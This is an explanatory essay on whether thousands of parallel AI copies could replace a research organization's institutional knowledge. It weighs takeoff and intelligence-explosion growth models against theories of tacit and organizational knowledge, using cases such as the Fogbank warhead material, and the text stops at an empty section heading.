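# Whether many parallel AI copies can replace the institutional knowledge of research and development organizations

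## What a research organization knows, and what an AI copy is

Research and development organizations are the companies, laboratories and agencies that turn ideas into working technology. What such an organization can do depends on its people, records, tools, routines and working relationships, which together make up its institutional knowledge. AI developers now build models that carry out parts of research, and they can run many copies of the same model at once. Many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that a company will run thousands or even millions of copies of an AI researcher to do the work of a far larger staff. It is less clear whether the copies can also stand in for the institutional knowledge of the staff they replace.

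In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI researchers and could do 900 times as much thinking as before.

The company has replaced its researchers' individual work, such as reading papers, writing code and planning experiments, but it may not have replaced what they did for one another. For example, one of the 1,000 may have remembered why a team dropped a promising method two years ago, and forty others may have known to ask that person.

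Davidson and Houlden's definition avoids this difficulty. In a footnote, they count any AI system that speeds up progress as much as 30 fast copies of each researcher would, whatever its strengths and weaknesses. If the copies lack something that the old staff had, the company has not yet reached the model's starting point. That is reasonable in a model of what happens afterwards, but it leaves open how a company would reach that point and how long that would take.

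### Where an organization keeps its know-how

Fogbank is a material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that the US Navy carries on submarines. The government made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, said in 2009 that the agency had few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood production had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities.

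The NNSA planned to build a new plant and spend two years relearning the process. The plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead came a year behind schedule. The problems and delay cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute material, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

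It is debatable how much of this to blame on lost know-how. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced, the agency denied having lost the knowledge, but granted that retirements after the old plant closed had made it harder to start again. GAO put much of the blame on management, citing an unrealistic construction schedule, a disagreement over safety rules, and money moved from the pilot plant to other programs. The $69 million therefore can't be attributed to lost know-how alone. The case is useful here because we can identify where the know-how used to be.

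MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* identified five places where an organization's memory is stored: employees' minds, their relationships, databases and files, work processes, and products. It drew on interviews about 22 projects, mostly at very large companies.

Much of what people know is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how they can use but have not put into words, or cannot. Codified knowledge is know-how that somebody has written down or built into a tool, so that others can use it without meeting its source. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on supplying AI software agents with a company's know-how, cites the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi, who held that companies gain their competitive advantage by turning tacit knowledge into codified knowledge. The NNSA had codified little of its knowledge about Fogbank. It learned that certain techniques strongly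 affected the material's quality only when it put money back into the pilot plant in 2004. If anyone in the 1980s knew this, they probably took the knowledge with them when they left.

Documents, code and tools hold the codified part of an organization's knowledge. A tool can hold know-how that its user never acquires. In an example from MIT Sloan Management Review, McDonald's designed machines that make it almost impossible to overcook a hamburger. Products also store lessons, because engineers carry what they learned from one version into the next. When the government dismantled the Fogbank plant, it also got rid of whatever know-how the equipment embodied.

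An organization also stores what it has learned in routines, its repeated ways of working. At the chipmaker Analog Devices, members of a product development team wrote one-page reviews of their performance every week, the team compared them, and managers used the results to change the development process. Few companies learn this way from one-off events. Investment banks, for instance, often assemble experts to devise a unique deal for a client and lose the approach when the team disbands. Research laboratories risk the same loss because much of their work is one-off.

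Writing a lesson down does not create a routine. The NNSA had warned its staff, in a report on the lessons of an earlier warhead program, that past success with a process is often a poor guide to whether they can repeat it. The agency still put off developing a substitute for Fogbank until 2007, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

People in an organization also learn whom to ask. Researchers call a group's shared sense of who knows what a transactive memory system, and Argote and Ren (2012) stress that it takes time to develop. As people work together, they find out what each colleague is and is not good at, and they divide later work accordingly. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, employees were about five times more likely to turn to friends or colleagues for an answer than to other sources, and they usually opened a database only after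 a colleague had pointed them to the right entry. The figure dates from the days of Lotus Notes, and better search has surely changed it, but employees still depend on colleagues. *Knowledge Activation* lists obstacles that engineers new to a large codebase still face: they cannot tell why a practice works, they lack the background to absorb it, and they have to do the slow work of building relationships to get it explained. Where nobody knows whom to ask, a knowledge silo forms, a part of the organization whose knowledge does not reach other parts that need it.

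### What an AI copy is

An AI copy, or instance, is one running session of an AI model. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the others. Training adjusts the weights, which hold whatever the model knows before it starts a task. Each copy also has its own context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier steps. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from the news outlet Transformer, put the longest windows at one to two million tokens. Tokens are pieces of words, and two million of them come to about 25 novels.

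Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it. Anything a copy works out after that exists only in its context, unless the copy or its operator records it. Products that seem to remember a user keep notes in a separate database and look them up. Transformer compares them to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Developers can train the model further, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To limit this, they mix old material with the new or add small trainable layers on top of the frozen weights.

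Predictions differ on whether AI models will soon learn on the job, as employees do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, while Sholto Douglas of the AI developer Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution within 2026. Testing has also lagged. According to *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, existing evaluations do not show whether a system has truly absorbed a new fact, for example by dropping an old belief that the fact contradicts.

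Frozen weights were still the norm in November 2026, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) reported an exception. An openly available model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed its own errors and edited its own weights without a training run, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Its accuracy only rose over eight consecutive sessions. Smaller models in one family made no edit or damaged themselves. Because the gain is in the weights, every copy that a developer starts from the edited version would have it from the start. However, the tests used graded problems and did not show that a model can absorb a laboratory's working knowledge.

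Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of the company's coding tool, describes what copies share in practice. One session leads and starts several others as teammates. Each teammate loads the project's standing instructions and receives a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. The sessions then share project files, a task list and messages. So if one copy discovers that a measuring script is faulty, the others keep using it until the first copy repairs the shared file or sends each of them a separate message.

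Working as a team adds coordination overhead, which is the time and effort spent dividing work, keeping everyone informed and combining the results. Anthropic warns that this overhead rises with the size of the team, that extra teammates bring diminishing returns, and that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work. It suggests starting with three to five teammates for most jobs, far fewer than 30,000. That advice is for users of one experimental product and doesn't set a ceiling on what copies can do.

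Copies do have an advantage that no employee has. The economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new instances can begin with identical weights and contexts. An operator could let one copy read a project's whole archive (if it fits) and then start a hundred more from that point, with no onboarding. But their contexts diverge as soon as they take up different tasks, and the archive has to exist. In the Fogbank program of 2000, 30,000 copies would have found few records, a pilot plant and hardly anyone to ask.

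### More copies, faster copies and smarter copies

Forecasts often combine several kinds of improvement into one number. Davidson and Houlden do so openly. In their model, AI software "doubles" when a company can run twice as many copies on the same hardware, or when the copies gain speed or ability worth as much as doubling their number. They concede that this conversion is speculative. In one of their examples, 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed become 30 million far more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. The number of researchers grows a thousandfold and their speed fourfold, but the gain in ability is hard to quantify.

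More copies provide more parallel labour, meaning researchers working at the same time, which helps to the extent that the work can be divided. Trammell notes that two teams that produce the same blueprint are worth little more than one, and copies of one model are especially prone to this duplication because their biases are so alike. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Economists call the diminishing returns from adding parallel researchers "stepping on toes" and model them by raising research input to a power λ, the parallelization exponent. At λ = 1 nothing is lost, and at λ = 0 extra input adds nothing. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, though they say they know of no good evidence for this value. With that exponent, multiplying the number of researchers by 30 multiplies their effective input by about 7.7.

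Trammell calls the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once "parallelization technology." Examples would be software for running teams of agents and a factory simulator that lets engineers test many changes side by side.

Faster copies have greater serial speed, meaning each one finishes sequential steps sooner. Greater speed avoids duplicated work, and in Davidson and Houlden's simplest calculation it accelerates progress more than adding researchers does. Thirty times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while thirty times the thinking speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast, with 900 times as much thinking. But faster thinking does not shorten experiments. If the NNSA's engineers had thought 30 times as fast, they would have planned each test batch of Fogbank sooner but waited just as long for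 the plant to make it.

For an AI company, the comparable constraint is experiment compute, the computing power available for testing research ideas. It does not grow with the number of copies, so on the same hardware each of the 30,000 copies has a thirtieth of what each of the 1,000 people had.

A smarter copy may need fewer experiments, but research taste, the skill of choosing, designing and interpreting experiments, can lag well behind other abilities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers' authors then graded the output. The agents completed all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small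 sample, and agents have been improving quickly. Even so, a company that ran thousands of those agents would have had ample engineering capacity but still lacked research taste.

### Four views

The dispute matters most for forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. One route to takeoff is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software, the better software does still more research, and progress accelerates even though computing hardware stays fixed. How soon and how fast this could happen depends partly on how well AI copies can do the work of a whole organization.

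People disagree about whether AI copies can replace an organization's know-how, and there are four main views. Some think enough copies can do an organization's research because their ability and effort will make up for whatever knowledge the former staff took with them. Others think know-how belongs to organizations rather than individuals, so a large group of able newcomers, human or AI, does not yet have it. A third group agrees that organizations have their own know-how but expects AI workers to copy and pool it far more easily than people ever could. A fourth group thinks the difficulty of dividing and testing the work limits what the copies can do, however much each one knows.

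## The view that enough copies can do an organization's research

People who expect AI copies to do an organization's research mostly reason from economic models of growth, in which labour and computing power together produce better AI software. They argue that AI would supply so much labour that a company could waste most of it and still progress several times as fast as before.

### Why there would be so many copies

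Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the hardware a company used for training can later run a great many copies. In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company devotes as much computing to running its AI researchers as it did to training them, about 10^21 calculations a second, and that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15. If each calculation is as useful in the AI as in an expert's brain, the company gets the thinking of a million people. For a staff of 1,000, that is roughly the 30 fast copies of each researcher in their definition of full automation.

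Eth and Davidson had made the general case five months earlier, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They argued that soon after developing AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and progress would jump. Progress would then keep accelerating only if better AI sped up research enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, since researchers find the easiest ones first. Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and concluded that software had probably improved faster. In their model, this means that progress accelerates.

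AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about a fictional company called OpenBrain, has similar numbers. Its *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" partly by quantity. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast. OpenBrain reaches this level in March 2027. By November it has 400,000 copies of a much more capable model, Agent-5, which the scenario describes as a near-perfect hive mind "linked by a global memory bank" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*). If copies could work together that well, OpenBrain would have little trouble with coordination or knowledge silos, but AI 2027 stipulates this ability and does not derive it from the number of copies.

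### How more labour becomes faster progress

Davidson and Houlden are more explicit about what a larger staff is worth. If we leave out the constants, which only set the units, their model has three parts:

- Research input: R = L^α × C^(1−α)
- Speed at which software improves: R^λ × S^(1−β)
- Labour: L grows in proportion to S

Here S is the level of AI software, L is the labour that goes into improving it, and C is experiment compute, which is held fixed. In the last line, better software supplies more labour, which in turn goes into improving the software.

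The exponent α sets how much labour matters compared with experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden use 0.5, which gives the two equal weight. The parallelization exponent λ is 0.6. The exponent β represents how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better, and their central values imply a β of 0.25.

With compute fixed, the speed of progress depends on labour raised to the power λ × α. Davidson and Houlden call this product p, and their central values give 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If a company doubled its research labour overnight, its software would improve about 23% faster (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Their range for p is 0.15 to 0.6, which makes a large difference when labour grows a lot.

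| Value of p | Speed of progress with twice the labour | Speed of progress with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 7.9 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 63 times |

So a thousandfold rise in parallel labour speeds up progress about 8 times at the exponent's central value, 3 times at the low end and 63 times at the high end. These figures illustrate the exponent and are not Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the speed-up a company would get when it first automates its research.

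The low end of the range supports this view, since even a company whose extra researchers mostly get in one another's way makes nearly three times as much progress as before. But the high end is 22 times the low end, and there is no good evidence for the value of λ, one of the two numbers that make up p.

A λ measured on people also may not suit AI copies. A human field that grows quickly has to take on less able researchers, whereas the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first, which would make λ higher for copies. But the copies' similarity would make it lower. A power law also implies that adding researchers always helps at least a little, while Trammell argues that useful parallel work has a limit.

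### What Davidson and Houlden forecast

Davidson and Houlden base the initial speed-up mainly on what AI researchers expect. In one survey, five researchers considered exactly this workforce of 30 fast copies per person. They thought AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing computing power, so they convert the mean to a tenfold speed-up of software progress. When the same researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs and more small-scale experiments, the result was a 28-fold speed-up.

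AI 2027 bases another estimate on interviews with AI researchers, who said they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. From this answer and a few other assumptions, it calculates that the same workforce would speed up software progress by a factor of 21, even with so little compute per worker.

Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. One reason for caution is that weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. A thousandfold rise in labour also gives about 8 at p = 0.3, but this is a coincidence.

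Progress after the initial jump depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software comes sooner than the last. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for r is 1.2, which means each doubling at first takes about 3% less time than the one before. They also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its physical limit. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit, and progress then slows.

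When Davidson and Houlden run the model many times with different values, about 60% of the runs produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about 20% produce more than ten. A year of progress here means total AI progress at recent rates, so three years correspond to six years of progress in software alone. The forecast applies to a company that never pauses to let people understand new developments, check safety or assess legal risk. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

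### Better researchers or more of them

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a new model that depends less on the number of copies, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The group objects to Davidson and Houlden converting every improvement into an equivalent number of parallel workers. It considers the quality of an AI's research taste a much more natural unit.

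In the new model, AI first replaces a company's entire coding staff, then matches the research taste of its best human researcher, and finally improves itself without people. For coding, the group raises parallel labour to a power of about 0.5, so having a hundred times as many coders is worth about as much as having the original number work ten times as fast. It then combines coding labour with experiment compute, treating each as hard to replace with the other. As coding becomes abundant, the company runs short of compute for experiments, and extra coders add less and less.

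Research taste has no such penalty. The group multiplies taste by the number of experiments a company can run, so copies that choose and interpret experiments twice as well double the company's research effort. In the December version, the best human researchers got 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as typical ones, and AI could eventually do much better than the best humans.

In AI 2027's earlier estimates, too, very large gains depended on having better researchers as well as plenty of coders. According to Davidson and Houlden, its forecasters expected a superhuman coder to speed up software progress by a factor of 5 and a superhuman AI researcher to speed it up by a factor of 417.

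But better taste alone may not be enough to keep progress accelerating. Under the median estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling took less time than the last.

The group has since become somewhat more optimistic about AI's coding and research taste. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Another update in mid-2026 cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Partly because of these results, Lifland raised his estimate of the gap between the best and typical researchers from 3.7 to 4 and expected AI's taste to improve faster.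 The group also began to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can use its software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model.

The P-Zero result seems at odds with the Princeton and UK AI Security Institute experiment, in which agents got stuck on open-ended research questions. The most likely explanations are that the models differed and that taste is easier to show when a task has a checkable answer. If taste matters as much as the AI Futures Project thinks, a company's copies have to choose experiments about as well as its best people did. Those people probably owed some of their skill to knowing what the laboratory had already tried.

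### A slow, a normal and an automated company

Another argument for large speed-ups does not start from a growth model. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) asks readers to imagine an AI company with fewer, worse researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who thinks this company would struggle should expect a company with better, faster and more numerous researchers to do correspondingly well.

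The comparison is between three imaginary companies, each with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of use of an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Typical researcher at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
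| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company represents one with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt and Lifland take both figures from AI 2027 and say their own estimates are close.

They guess that the normal company would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what the slow company achieves in its week. The automated company's advantage over the normal one is at least as large in most respects, so they expect automation to make progress at least 10 times faster, with a best guess of about 20.

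Greenblatt and Lifland account for the difficulty of coordinating a large staff by making the two steps unequal. The normal company has 5 times as many people as the slow one, and the automated company has 50 times as many as the normal one. The two increases have about the same effect if λ is 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger one, because 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. A λ of 0.3 is a much harsher penalty for large staffs than Davidson and Houlden's constant 0.6.

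It also means the number of copies contributes less to the result than their speed or ability. Having 50 times as many researchers helps about as much as making the existing ones 3 times as fast, but the automated researchers are 50 times as fast, and also better. So the argument mostly supports fast and able copies, and gives much weaker support to large numbers of ordinary ones.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt the objection that today's AI companies are at a special point, where losing researchers hurts a lot but gaining them helps little. They compare such a point to growing wheat, where a farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop but gains little from a hundred times the water without more land. In AI research, the computing power available to researchers has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, without an obvious point at which extra computing or extra labour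 stopped being useful.

They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and have only mediocre AI researchers. Our normal company would look to these aliens the way an automated company looks to us. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that better labour could hardly help, and we could be making the same mistake unless we have specific evidence that our situation is different.

A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that the slow company has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and today's researchers would hardly know how to use so many. AI companies have developed their methods around the current ratio of labour to compute. Computing power did grow enormously after 2012, but over years, and research practices changed along with it.

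According to the commenter, the fair comparison is with a slow company that had always had few people and a vast number of chips. It would have learned to finish big training runs in a day and to automate much of the search for good settings. It would still be slower than today's companies, but not nearly as slow as one that suddenly lost most of its staff and time. Nobody, including the commenter, can say how much slower it would be. Readers who are sure the slow company would fail may be picturing the shock of the change more than the lasting effect of having less labour.

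This objection concerns institutional knowledge, although the commenter didn't use the term. Methods that suit a certain number of people and chips are routines, and a company that suddenly replaces its staff with 200,000 fast copies inherits routines designed for 4,000 people. But the commenter acknowledged that the copies, unlike the slow company's researchers, would have 50 years of working time to develop new methods. The objection therefore makes the tenfold estimate less certain, but it doesn't show that an automated company would be slow.

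Another commenter worried about duplication: a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. This commenter accepted the overall argument but thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Someone replied that even at λ = 0.4, 50 times as many workers would make research about 5 times as fast. The person who chose 0.4 called it about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering. Greenblatt and Lifland assume someone has already solved the related problem of copies that think too much alike.

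### Where organization enters the models

All of these models reduce the difficulty of organizing researchers to an exponent on the amount of parallel labour. Davidson and Houlden guess 0.6, the AI Futures Project uses about 0.5, and Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 and then 0.3. These values are based on judgment or on experience with human researchers, because nobody has yet run a laboratory of 200,000 AI researchers.

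Organization also enters two other estimates, both times as an advantage for AI. When Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software is from its physical limits, they include a factor of 3 to 10 because copies might share their internal states directly, avoiding the slowness of language. Greenblatt and Lifland's 50-fold speed includes an allowance for AI researchers coordinating better. These guesses are reasonable, but neither accounts for know-how that the old staff had and the copies lack.

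The exponent λ also affects whether progress accelerates. In Davidson and Houlden's model, that depends on r, which equals λ × α divided by β. If λ were 0.3 for AI copies and the other central values stayed the same, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling of software would then take about 7% longer than the last, and there would be no software intelligence explosion.

Davidson and Houlden's simulations draw p and r separately, so a run with heavy losses from parallel work can still have a high r. They defend this by saying that the best evidence is about r itself, but that evidence comes mostly from human researchers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden lower this to 1.2 after five adjustments, including ones for the fixed amount of computing and for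 software getting harder to improve. None accounts for how well AI copies work together. Their range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, is wide enough to include a bad outcome, but they did not choose it with this problem in mind.

The human record also comes from laboratories that kept most of their know-how as they grew, so new researchers could learn from colleagues which methods had failed and why. An estimate of r from those laboratories includes the effect of this help. It may be a poor guide to a company that replaces its whole staff with copies at once, unless the copies get the same help in some other form.

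The equations represent what an organization knows only through the quality of its software and the taste of its researchers. Suppose two companies have equally good software, equally able copies and the same number of chips, but one has kept its records and the people who can explain them, while the other has lost both. In Davidson and Houlden's model, they progress at the same speed from the first day. A single exponent also cannot distinguish two teams repeating each other's work from one team waiting for another's answer, although a company would fix these problems differently.

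Forecasters who hold this view can reasonably reply that fast copies could rebuild much of the missing know-how. Copies working 50 times as fast as people would need about five weeks for a task that takes people five years. Even if the automated company had to relearn a great deal, it could be far ahead by the end of the year. The reply is strongest for know-how that copies can recover by reading old code and reasoning about it. If they have to repeat large experiments instead, they will have to share a fixed supply of chips and wait for the results.

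## The view that know-how belongs to organizations, not individuals

A long line of work in philosophy, economics and sociology suggests that much of a research organization's know-how is never written down, that no single member has all of it, and that reading and reasoning are often not enough to recover it. If so, a million copies of a company's best researcher would have only part of the organization's know-how, and even fast copies often could not rebuild the rest in weeks.

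### From one person's skill to an organization's memory

The philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge from the skills of individuals. He wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how. Medical students can memorize a textbook's list of symptoms, but the list is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. A teacher can point to examples, but the students must discover for themselves whatever the teacher can't put into words.

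A developer who copies a model's weights copies its skills too, including any that nobody can describe. AI can also learn such skills. The economist Noah Smith points out in his newsletter Noahpinion that researchers spent decades looking for the principles behind human conversation with little success, and then language models learned to converse anyway. The models learned from examples, so whether AI can learn a research organization's skills depends on whether there are enough examples of its work.

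The economist Friedrich Hayek was more concerned with how knowledge is spread over many people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that central planners could never gather all the facts they needed. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows which cargo ships are sailing half empty. Such facts change constantly, and statistics about them leave out the useful details. Hayek wanted the people on the spot to decide, using prices to learn what they needed to know about everyone else. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its users need to know only that the price has risen to start using less.

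But Hayek allowed that a group of well-chosen experts might be in the best position to hold scientific knowledge, although someone would still have to choose them. His argument therefore applies more to the daily running of a laboratory than to its science. It also applies to AI copies, since copies working on different tasks learn different things.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines as an organization's counterpart to a person's skills. They proposed that an organization retains its know-how mainly by using it. Firms also keep records, but recording everything would often cost too much even where it was possible. A factory keeps running because its members know how to do their jobs and when to do each part. On an assembly line, the arrival of a half-finished product makes the next step possible and is also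 the worker's signal to begin. Newcomers already have ordinary senses and language, but they still have to learn which action each signal calls for.

If an organization retains know-how by using it, it tends to lose the know-how it no longer uses. Three years after a factory drops a product, nobody there has to remember how to machine its parts. This fits the case of Fogbank, which the government had stopped making years before it needed more.

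Nelson and Winter acknowledged that their account best suits organizations that make visibly the same thing for years. They wrote that R&D laboratories "do not fit neatly into the routine operation mold."

Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander came closest to addressing the question about copies in *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology* (1992). They argued that if knowledge belonged only to individuals, a firm could change what it was able to do just by changing its staff. Hiring people does not have that effect, so part of the knowledge must lie in how members cooperate. They include in this knowing who knows what and knowing how to organize a research team. They think firms grow by building on the relationships they already have because new ways of cooperating are hard to acquire.

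Firms do reproduce their own technology, however, and Kogut and Zander warn that doing so makes the technology easier for rivals to imitate. So they think a group's know-how can be copied, but that hiring able people does not supply it.

Toyota is a standard example. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, note that people had written more than 300 books about the company, yet many other carmakers had long struggled to imitate it. They argue that managers often knew what to do and wanted to do it, but could not get their organizations to carry it out. Many good practices depend on people cooperating because they expect to go on working together, an expectation that a book can't create. Nelson and Winter similarly describe routines as partly a truce between members whose interests differ. AI copies that reliably do what their operator asks may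 not need such a truce, so a company staffed by them might be able to do without some of the know-how that human organizations rely on.

Noahpinion gives a more extreme example, the German optics company Zeiss. If one of its mirrors for chipmaking machines were the size of Germany, the highest bump would be a millimeter. Smith believes that nobody at Zeiss could explain how the company makes mirrors this smooth, because the work depends on many employees who each use different small tricks, often without noticing. He argues that China would otherwise have stolen the method or paid former employees to reveal it. That is some evidence for his view, but rivals may also lack the equipment or suppliers.

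### The case against a fast takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson used a related idea in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought one project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many small pieces of knowledge that many parties develop, trade and copy from one another, and rarely from a few deep insights. He argued that a project that tried to improve on its own would therefore miss most of what others found. Hanson gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team invented a great deal but did not outgrow the rest of the industry.

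Language models fit each position only in part. They need a huge stock of knowledge, as Hanson expected, but one company can acquire much of it at once by training a model on what millions of people have written.

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economic growth, argues that knowledge is spread over so many parties because one person can learn only so much. His 2015 book *Why Information Grows* calls that maximum a "personbyte." Anything that takes more than a personbyte to make requires a group whose members know different things and have the right connections to one another. Firms have a limit too, because these connections are costly to maintain, so the most complex products require networks of firms. In Hidalgo's terms, a million copies of one human expert would all hold the same personbyte.

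An AI model's weights already hold more facts than any person could learn. The limit on how much one individual can know applies better to what a copy learns after training, which has to fit in its context window.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of organizations learning to use them. Electric motors, for example, brought factories large gains only after decades, when owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around them. This is a good reason to expect hospitals or manufacturers to take years to benefit from AI, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress inside an AI company, which can reorganize its own research without waiting for its customers to reorganize.

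### Judgment formed in conversation

The sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne make their case about science, the area where Hayek and Nelson and Winter were most hesitant. Collins spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves. He once sent a few of them a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called the paper professionally done, but the physicists recognized it as fringe work and chose not to study it further.

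*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists eight reasons for this decision. Some are fairly easy to check: the physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, and the author had achieved little in science. Others are harder to turn into a rule, such as the style of the paper and a sense that attacks on relativity were out of date. Collins and Thorne hold that scientists learn to make these judgments mostly by talking with one another in small, closed groups. Language models learn from text and don't take part in those conversations. When an idea is new, almost nothing has been written that would show whether it is promising or hopeless.

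Their other example is an early type of carbon dioxide laser. People who worked from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. People who had spent time with a group whose laser worked were likely to copy its practice of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, so the laser might work even if the builder did not know why. It was not widely understood until later that a long lead had too much inductance.

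The laser is the stronger example, because the diagram lacked something a builder needed. A model with a search engine could check several of the physicists' reasons for ignoring the fringe paper. Collins and Thorne admit that a model might reach the same verdict from written sources, but they object that a model that judged ideas by how often they appear in print would reject everything new.

Collins and Thorne tested models on a puzzle rather than on the fringe paper. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant chooses between boxes that hold a car or a goat, but set it after an apocalypse. Every model gave the usual advice for winning the car, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. All ten people whose answers they counted did consider this. Those models are now old, and Collins and Thorne expected later ones to do better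 once people had written about the puzzle. The test is therefore hard to use, because they would not take a later success as evidence of better reasoning.

Collins and Thorne also conclude that language models fail when a question goes beyond what people have already discussed in writing. Mathematics is a strong counterexample. An AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Noahpinion notes had been open for 87 years. Collins and Thorne could answer that mathematics resembles what they call "hypernormal" science, in which researchers agree so fully on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They accept that machines can contribute to that kind of science.

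Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, likewise treat mathematics as an exception because it is so formal and well documented. They point out that papers in most sciences almost never report failures and dead ends. Researchers hear about these from technicians over lunch or from other scientists at conferences, and some of the knowledge disappears when a postdoc leaves. They suggest training one model only on what worked in a field and another on the failures as well, then comparing the two.

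AI research probably falls between mathematics and building early lasers. Its code and many of its results are already in digital form, but a team's reason for giving up on a method may not be.

### Practice and deployment

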